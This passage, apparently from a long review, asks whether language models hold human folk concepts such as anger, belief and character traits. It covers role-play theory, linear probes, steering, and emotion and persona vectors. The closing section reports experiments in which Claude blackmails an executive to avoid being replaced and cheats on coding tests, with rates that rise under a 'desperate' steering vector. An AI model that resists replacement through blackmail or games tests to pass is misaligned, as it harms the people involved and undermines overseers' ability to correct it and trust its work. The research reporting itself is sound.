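In a second task, the model was shown which set of objects someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. Psychologists already knew that people making such inferences assume others are rational. GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's answers at 0.97. So the model matched people's assumptions about how others choose, including the errors in those assumptions, much more closely than it matched how people actually choose. The description route predicts this result. Liu, Geng and colleagues also suggest that editors remove mistakes from much of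 the text models are trained on, which would weaken the production route.

However, the effect depended on the step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions correlated at only 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices. The test may also be biased against the production route. People write a great deal while they are angry but rarely write anything while choosing between gambles, so the training text probably contains far more advice about expected value than records of such choices.

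Later results are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) concludes that models act as consistent, rational agents and do not replicate human decision-making. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), leading conversational models became more human-like when they were given only a small sample of a gamble's outcomes, while reasoning models changed less. Since post-training differs between these types of model, such experiments can't isolate what a network learned from human text.

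### Language models as models of agents

A network's concepts of mind begin as concepts of other people, however the network acquires them. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explains how such concepts could affect what the network itself writes. He starts from the familiar idea that people form intentions based on their beliefs and desires, and adds that a writer's intention produces a text.

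Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a writer's own state affects their writing. These claims correspond roughly to steps 4 to 6.

As an illustration, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten propositions from a single author, without a byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. A probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, 89% of its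 output was A-type.

The network as a whole had no consistent view of this world, since the articles contradicted one another, but it could write like an author who had one. The example shows that prediction can lead a network to infer a hidden author even when nobody labels the authors. It can't show that anger or belief is among the hidden causes of real text, because Andreas chose the causes in the example.

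Andreas also reviewed experiments on real text. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one unit whose activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether reviewers had liked a film. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit could be tracking the tone of the review instead of the reviewer's opinion, because the two nearly always go together in product reviews.

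The evidence about goals has a similar problem. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Andreas interprets this as a model simulating an author who wants to tell the truth. But a model could also have learned that careful-sounding passages tend to contain true statements, without representing anyone's goals. Andreas cautiously describes all these results as evidence of "narrow slices" of belief, desire and intention.

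### Role-play

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) stresses that a language model is a mathematical model of the distribution of tokens in human text, and is very unlike a person who shares a world with other speakers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes a way to keep using folk psychology despite this difference. A chatbot's text begins with a hidden description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues it as such a character would. We can describe the character as believing or wanting things, as long as we remember that the model is playing a role.

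They also took an idea from a 2022 forum post by a writer called Janus, that the model together with the procedure for choosing tokens is a simulator, and the characters are its simulacra. The simulator has a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, whereas an actor learns one part in advance. Each new sentence narrows the range.

Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones and names an object that fits them at the end. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. There was never a secret object, unless the chatbot had written one down in notes the user couldn't see.

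The same thing could happen with a mood. Suppose that a network is writing the replies in the dialogue about the angry or calm speaker. At the start, it has no fact about the speaker's mood to use. It gives a hostile reply a probability of 0.45, and a random draw determines whether the reply is hostile. If it is, the network will then assign a high probability to the speaker being angry, and more hostile replies will follow. The first hostile reply therefore comes before the anger, whereas in a person the anger comes first and causes the reply. Once the anger is established, though, it affects later replies in the usual way.

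Shanahan and colleagues limited these claims to models without post-training, and said that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down in other models. Training a model to play one assistant should leave less to chance at the start of a conversation. According to the persona selection account, a later development of the idea, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining.

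### The network or the character?

The folk description of a chatbot, if it is true of anything, is probably not true of the network as a whole. A network that writes a quarrel between a furious husband and a calm wife isn't both furious and calm. It may also be playing different characters for thousands of people at once, such as a patient tutor for one and a villain for another. Andreas holds that beliefs exist only for the individual agents that a model represents in a given context. Shanahan and colleagues go further and say that the simulator has no beliefs or goals.

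The other candidate is the character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot, trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, that insists France are the champions. In their view, the chatbot is playing a helpful person who believes this, and doesn't literally believe it itself. If saying that the character believes it is like saying that Sherlock Holmes believes Moriarty is dangerous, then it is true only within a story, and step 7 fails.

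Unlike Holmes, a chatbot with access to an email account can send someone an email. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who is tricked into sending money gets little comfort from hearing that the chatbot was only playing a role. They admit that the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so then begins to look moot. This point is about consequences, which a puppet can have too. The chatbot differs from a puppet because its own network, rather than someone else, works out what the character should do next, using whatever it represents about the character.

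The folk description therefore most plausibly applies to the process of running the network in a particular conversation. When a laptop runs a chess program, we say that the program is threatening the queen. We don't say this of the laptop, which may also be playing music, even though everything the program does is a physical event in the laptop. Similarly, "the assistant is angry with this user" could be true if states in the network played the role of anger in that conversation.

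The character would also have to be fairly stable. If a small change of wording can replace an assistant that wants one thing with an assistant that wants another, saying what the assistant wants explains little about its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think language models clearly have representations, but ask whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as pursuing goals. Their evidence, some of it from games, was suggestive but inconclusive.

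Language models could count against folk concepts as well as for them. *Deflating Deflationism* proposes that, since people readily apply words like "belief" to language models, philosophers should look for a natural kind that would make sense of this usage. If there is no such kind, the paper allows that it might be right to replace the folk concept with scientific ones.

### Imitation without copying

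In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an excellent actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. If it did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a network that learns to predict how Alice behaves when she is angry likewise doesn't become angry, even when it uses the prediction to imitate her.

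People often predict what an angry person will do by becoming a little angry themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works only because people have similar brains. A network starts with nothing like a human brain to use as a template. It also has to keep several possibilities open at once. In the dialogue, for example, it could be 89% sure that the speaker was angry, and being angry itself would be a poor way to represent that probability.

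This is a good argument against the idea that predicting angry people puts the whole network into an angry state, but it is less effective against step 6. Drunkenness is a good example because it ruins the skills the actress needs. A state that affected only one character's lines wouldn't interfere with the rest of the network's work. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk. A similar part for anger in a network would be enough for step 6 if it governed the assistant's behaviour. They would deny that this makes the anger real, but they seem to mean anger as a feeling, which goes beyond step 6.

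Experiments outside psychology show that a model can predict well while using the wrong variables. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a network to predict their positions. It predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. If the network had been using something like Newton's theory, it should have learned the pattern easily. Instead, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this failure occurred even with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens.

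The comparison with text has limits. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet followed a simple ellipse. A network can predict such orbits well by using ellipses, and working out the forces would not improve its predictions, just as replacing the tally with a concept of anger would not improve a network's predictions in the simple dialogue. Other networks have inferred causes that were absent from their training data. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belonged.

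So the objection doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that step 5 needs its own evidence, however well a model imitates people. Vafa and colleagues' method suggests one way to get it. They repeatedly train a network on a few examples with arbitrary labels that depend only on some hidden state, and look at how it labels new cases. Two scores measure the result:

- respecting the state: how often two cases in the same state get the same label;
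- distinguishing states: how often two cases in different states get different labels.

A network that gives everything the same label scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, so we need both measures to show that a network has picked up the state.

Researchers could run this test on moods. They could give a model a few passages, labeling those with angry speakers "blue" and those with calm speakers "green". They could then have it label a coldly polite letter from someone who has just discovered a betrayal and a cheerful exchange of insults between friends. A model with something like the folk concept of anger should label the letter blue and the insults green, while one that only counts hostile phrases would probably do the reverse.

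## What do linear directions show about human concepts in models?

Researchers who look for a direction for anger rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied a network that represented each word as a vector. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", as though a single direction represented the change from male to female.

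The evidence for linear directions was patchy. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and complained that most of them used it too loosely to test. The strong version, that networks represent every feature as a direction, has clear counterexamples. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and texts, which would replace a claim too vague to test, such as "models represent anger linearly", with a testable one, such as "a direction in layer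 20 of this model separates angry product reviews from calm ones".

### Reading, changing and composing

The hypothesis also runs together several claims about what one can do with a direction. If h is the list of activations for some text, the claims about anger are:

- reading: there are fixed weights w and a constant b for which the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b is positive when the text is angry and negative when it is calm;
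- changing: there is a fixed vector v such that adding some multiple of v to h makes the model continue as if the text were angrier, and alters nothing unrelated, such as the language;
- composing: the activations for an angry text in French are roughly a common starting point plus a vector for anger plus a vector for French.

Probing tests whether a concept can be read from a model's activations, while steering tests whether changing those activations changes the model's behavior as expected. One test can succeed when the other fails. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a probe may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

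Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how these claims fit together at the last step of a language model. There the model compares a vector λ for the context with a vector γ for each word it might write next:

P(word | context) ∝ exp(λ · γ(word))

It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

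Park and colleagues defined a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the differences between the paired vectors all point the same way, that shared direction works as a probe, because the odds of the female word depend on how far λ lies along it. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding a matching vector to λ raises the odds of female words without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether to capitalize a word.

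They then tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights. The concepts included plurals, translation from English to French, and the relation of a country to its capital. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts. In one demonstration, the model's top prediction after "Long live the" was "king". When Park and colleagues added the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the top prediction, and when they added more of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

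Once the pairs line up, the mathematics more or less guarantees that such steering will work, so the real discovery is that they line up. But the proofs cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, which nobody has fully explained. The method also needs pairs of single words that differ in one respect. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) object that this rules out complex concepts and ones that depend on context. Anger is surely one, since a furious letter and a calm one differ in more than a word. For such concepts, researchers usually compare activations for whole texts.

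### Anger in two dimensions

Imagine a network whose activations consist of only two numbers. Over a set of angry texts they average (3, 2), and over a set of calm texts they average (1, 0). The direction from calm to angry is the difference:

(3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2)

The point halfway between the averages is (2, 1). To classify a new text, a researcher can check which side of this point it falls on, measured along the direction:

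score = 2(h₁ − 2) + 2(h₂ − 1) = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 6

The average angry text scores 4 and the average calm text scores −4. A new text at (2, 0) scores −2, so the probe labels it calm. To steer the network towards anger, the researcher could add half of the direction to this point, which moves it to (3, 1) and raises its score to 2. The score had to rise because the researcher moved the point towards the angry side, so steering is informative only if the network's writing also changes.

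In this example, the probe's weights and the steering vector are both (2, 2), but they match only because of the units chosen. Suppose someone records the second activation in units half as large, so that all its values double. The averages are now (3, 4) and (1, 0), so the second number in the steering vector doubles, giving (2, 4). The probe's second weight must instead halve, giving (2, 1), for every text to get the same score as before.

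This is one reason that Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, call the hypothesis a family of claims. Their example is a vector that Arditi and colleagues found, which affects whether a model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues added the vector to the model's activations, which has an effect that depends on the vector's length. They also removed the activations' component along the vector, which has the same effect whatever the vector's length. Both procedures worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported them as evidence for a single direction. Yao and colleagues accept both procedures but say that each supports a different claim.

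The units matter for composition too. Park and colleagues showed that stretching or skewing the last layer's activations doesn't change the model's predictions if the word vectors change to match, so training doesn't determine the angles between directions. They chose a way of measuring angles that should put concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as sex and language, and most of their pairs were close to that. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* later extended the approach to hierarchies such as animal and mammal, with over 900 concepts.

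Right angles are weak evidence, though. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the patterns in both of these papers appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Adding the male-to-female vector did not affect the choice between "king" and "King", which is stronger evidence. A space this large also means that a network can represent both human concepts and others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can hold, even if each must be readable by a linear probe, grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

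### Exclamation marks and nonsense labels

Suppose the angry texts in the example came from online arguments and contained far more exclamation marks than the calm ones. The network's first number might track anger and its second exclamation marks, or both might track exclamation marks and the network might not represent anger at all. In either case the averages could still be (3, 2) and (1, 0), so the researcher would find the same direction.

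If only the first number tracks anger, the probe wrongly classifies a birthday message at (1, 3) as angry, with a score of 2. A coldly furious letter at (3, 0) scores 0, which is on the boundary between angry and not angry. Steering with (2, 2) would add both anger and exclamation marks, and a reader who saw the result would probably think the experiment had worked.

To separate anger from punctuation, researchers can collect angry and calm texts with and without exclamation marks, in equal numbers. If the first number tracks anger, the averages become (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the direction becomes (2, 0). If both numbers track punctuation, the two averages are equal and there is no direction. But this works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of. Park and colleagues mention another confound. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French would also partly detect whether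 a text is about men. Their word pairs avoid this problem because the words in each pair, such as "king" and "roi", differ in little besides language.

Another worry is that a probe may learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can do this only by memorising which word got which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task.

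A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the nonsense task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was hardly any better at grammar but much better at nonsense, so its success at grammar is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second.

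Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a task with random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't help predict random labels.

Control tasks also don't rule out that a probe is detecting exclamation marks instead of anger. A probe that detected only exclamation marks would be highly selective, because it would do well on the angry and calm texts and badly on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property.

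Researchers can, however, design controls for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for an anger probe would shuffle the labels "angry" and "calm" among texts with the same number of exclamation marks.

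### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. The players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict a legal next move in Othello. The input was only a list of the squares played, such as A4, in order, with no description of the board or the discs' colours. The moves were random legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn.

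Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but more flexible probes recovered the board with high accuracy. They concluded that the network had learned to represent the board, but not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network with different labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These were the best accuracies across the network's layers, along with the result of always guessing the commonest colour for that square at that point in the game:

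| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Flexible probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe for colour failed because working out a disc's colour takes multiplication. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add up activations but can't multiply them together, so it can't get the colour from m and t, though a flexible probe can.

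Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by pushing its activations in the "mine" direction for a given square, to turn the opponent's disc there into the mover's. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors before the edit and 0.10 after it. Some parts of the network also attended only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's. This suggests that the network computes the board in terms of mine and yours, and that a powerful enough probe can work out the colours from the result.

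The Othello network predicts moves for both sides in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's, rather than on black and white, the obvious categories to a spectator. So a researcher can miss a linear representation by using the wrong category, and can also find a category that the network doesn't use. For example, a linear probe for anger that is right 75% of the time might be a poor match for a network that distinguishes anger at the reader from anger at someone else, while a flexible probe that is right 98% of the time might be computing anger from several other things.

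"Mine" is a convenient label for discs belonging to whoever moves next. The network doesn't play for either side, but someone who read only the label might think it had a sense of self.

Even in this simple case, the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where it got the whole board right. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions at that stage, which suggests that it was using both the board and something else.

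### Days of the week

Some concepts don't fit on a line at all. If the days of the week lay along a single direction from Monday to Sunday, the two ends would be far apart, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle avoids this. With the days numbered k = 0 to 6, each can have the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They counted a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation could split it into independent parts, such as a location's latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as two breeds of dog. The circles came close to this standard. They are still linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a plane within the activation space. Other researchers have reported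 spirals for numbers.

To see whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activations from Monday's position on the circle to another day's and averaged out the rest. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. The effect was clear in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which got 31 and 29 of the 49 answers right. GPT-2 also has a circle with the days in calendar order, but it got only 8 answers right, about as many as it would get by guessing.

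Points on the circle between Monday and Tuesday might stand for times in between, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant words such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. They also gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activations halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

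When a sentence left it unclear which day was meant, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle while staying close to one day or the other. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. This is fairly close to the everyday concept, since nobody thinks there is a day between Monday and Tuesday. They also cite a finding by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclical concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations. So anyone who found a smooth curve from irritation to fury in a model would have to check that ordinary text produces the points in between, and that those points lead to moderately angry writing.

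### A direction in a long conversation

Researchers usually find a direction using short, separate texts, but people have long conversations with chatbots. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction still separates answers in the same way during a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each with a factually right or wrong answer attached, and found a direction that separated the right answers from the wrong ones. When the same kind of question came after a short exchange in which the user announced that it was opposite day, the two groups of answers swapped places along the direction. The same reversal happened with a direction for ethical answers.

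The likely explanation was a confound. Chatbots usually give factual answers, so the direction might have tracked what the model was supposed to say rather than what was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore found a new direction using examples from both ordinary days and opposite days. This direction did not flip on opposite day, but it did flip in longer role-plays. In one, the chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In another, it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The flip affected answers about the topic of the conversation, while answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the same side. The same thing happened when the model read a script written by another model, but the effect was much weaker for a science-fiction story that was clearly labelled as one.

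The direction may have kept its meaning while the model, in its new role, treated different claims as factual. Or the direction may never have meant "factual" and only correlated with factuality in the conversations used to find it. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation but warn against assuming that a direction means the same thing throughout a conversation. They also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

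Context can also mislead a probe by shifting all the activations together. Gupta and colleagues found that the text before a weekday mainly moves the representations of all seven days together and leaves their arrangement intact. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a long conversation adds (−2, −1) to every activation. The average angry text moves from (3, 2) to (1, 1), where its score is −2, so the old probe labels it calm. The difference between angry and calm is still (2, 2), so steering might work as well as before.

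### What a direction establishes

If a probe passes controls for memorisation and obvious confounds, and steering changes only what it should, a researcher can reasonably say that the model represents the concept at that layer, for texts of that kind, and that the representation is one cause of what the model writes. It may be a small cause. The Othello network's direct route to legal moves shows that a model can reach the same output in other ways, and strong steering may produce activations that ordinary text never does.

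A model may learn a concept without encoding it as a linear direction. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models encode the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work had shown that models learn both relations well. The difference seems to arise because texts mention countries and their capitals together more often. Whether a model has a direction for a folk concept may therefore depend partly on how often people write about it, so a direction for anger would be more likely than one for a rarer mood.

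Linear directions support the idea that models trained on human text represent many human concepts, often in a simple form. They don't by themselves support anything stronger. When Park and colleagues added the male-to-female vector, LLaMA-2 wrote "queen". This suggests that LLaMA-2 represents the difference between male and female, but it doesn't show that either concept applies to the model itself.

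## Do emotion and character concepts govern a model's own behaviour?

Emotions are supposed to affect behaviour, so they test the argument from human text better than the difference between male and female, or the days of the week. A direction for anger might only help a model recognise angry writing, or it might also be active while the model writes its own replies. If it became active when someone obstructed the model, and then changed choices unrelated to the obstruction, the model would have a state that plays much of anger's role.

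### A map of emotion words

Two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sluggish to excited), account for much of the variation in how people rate emotions. Rage and gloom are both unpleasant, for example, but rage is high in arousal and gloom is low. Emotions plotted on these two axes form a rough circle, which psychologists call the affective circumplex.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues checked whether the 171 emotion vectors they had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were arranged in the same way. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first direction accounted for about 27% of the variation among the vectors and the second for about 14%. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in a 1977 study,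 position along the first direction correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories to the original design, and Gemma processed them. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell counted only valence as replicated, because the arousal axis appeared only in the later layers and moved off the second component when the analysis covered just the 45 rated emotions. Anger, fear and joy formed recognisable families in both models, although about a third of Gemma's emotions changed family when the sorting procedure used a different random seed.

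A base model has no assistant character, so this map can't depend on post-training having shaped one. Much of it doesn't depend on context either. Gemma first gives each token a fixed vector, before any layer takes context into account. Hollowell found that valence in these fixed vectors already correlated with human ratings at 0.48. Arousal correlated at only 0.18 but reached 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network, so the layers do add something. But other researchers had already recovered people's emotion ratings from plain lists of word vectors, which have no behaviour that an emotion could govern.

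The match with human ratings is therefore good evidence that these models represent emotion concepts, but it tells us nothing about the models' own states. Even the shape of the map of these concepts is unsettled. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a curve like a parabola, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions on two arms that meet at a neutral point.

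A test of other psychological concepts reached the same grade. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) took 43 questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety and curiosity and asked GPT-4 how similar each pair of items was. When they grouped the items by these scores, 66.2% fell into the category psychologists had given them, compared with 31.9% for random grouping. A program that only turns text into vectors, and never answers anyone, did about as well, so a system can do well on this test without having any behaviour of its own.

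### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured emotion vectors just before Claude replies. In one set of prompts, a user reports taking a painkiller and asks for advice, and only the dose varies. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The user's tone stayed the same, so the change wasn't simply a response to fear in the user's writing. The "afraid" vector could have represented how alarming the situation was, or the alarm that a good reply would convey.

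Researchers found that Claude keeps one representation for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. It uses the same pair whether the speaker is the user or the assistant. The Othello network was similar, in that "mine" meant the discs of whichever player was about to move. Claude seems to have no separate representation for the assistant's emotions, which is what we would expect if it treats the assistant as one more character. This leaves open whether the assistant has a realised state, because during the assistant's turn, the representation of the speaker's emotion is the one that can affect what the assistant does.

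In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived emotion directions from a model's own replies. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios without emotion words, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They told Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to reply to each one in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. To find a direction for each emotion, they compared the model's activations for the same event across the six emotions, which removed the effect of the event.

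Next, they dropped the instruction and added a direction while the model processed new events. The replies expressed the intended emotion 91.22% of the time, and 99.65% of the time when they instead stimulated a selected set of neurons and attention heads, which they call an emotion circuit.

Some of the evidence for these circuits is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they pushed the activations along the emotion direction, then showed that switching off the top few reduced the activations along that direction, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. Choosing the neurons this way nearly guarantees that result. The replies are better evidence, because the selection doesn't guarantee that a reader will find them angry.

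The replies are still limited evidence. The judge, another language model, was instructed to assess the tone of each reply. Stimulating the anger circuit also made the model reply angrily to 98.75% of the events that had turned out well. In the folk account, anger follows an offence, so the stimulation produced the expression of anger without its usual cause.

The result also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a direction worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. Qwen could still express those emotions when told to. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made it resistant to the added directions, but they didn't test this.

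### Character traits

A character trait, unlike a passing emotion, is supposed to explain what someone does over years. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait, another model wrote a list of questions and pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be malicious or to be kind. The researchers then found the trait's direction by averaging the model's activations over replies that showed the trait and subtracting the average over replies that did not.

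Adding one of these vectors made the trait stronger in later replies. The activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, also predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it, and the prediction was weaker among replies to similar instructions.

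A further experiment came closer to the folk idea of a trait because it changed the models themselves, and the changes persisted without any instruction. Chen and colleagues trained copies of the models on various sets of examples, some full of errors or bad advice, and measured how far each copy moved along the trait vectors. This movement correlated with the change in the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

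So the trait directions are active when the model itself replies, and they influence the reply. But the judge mostly scored replies for the same trait that had defined the vector. The concept of a flatterer also leads people to expect that he will hide bad news from his boss, and perhaps be rude to people who can't do anything for him. A sycophancy vector would be closer to a realised trait if adding it changed these behaviours too.

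### Blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors change decisions. In one scenario, Claude is a company's email assistant. It reads that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

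Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount made blackmail more common, but with a large amount, Claude sometimes told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Anyone familiar with anger could have predicted this, since angry people often hurt an enemy even when it also harms them.

In another experiment, Claude had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the experimenters subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. In runs where they didn't interfere, the vector became more active as attempts failed, peaked when Claude was considering a cheat, and subsided after the cheat had passed the tests.

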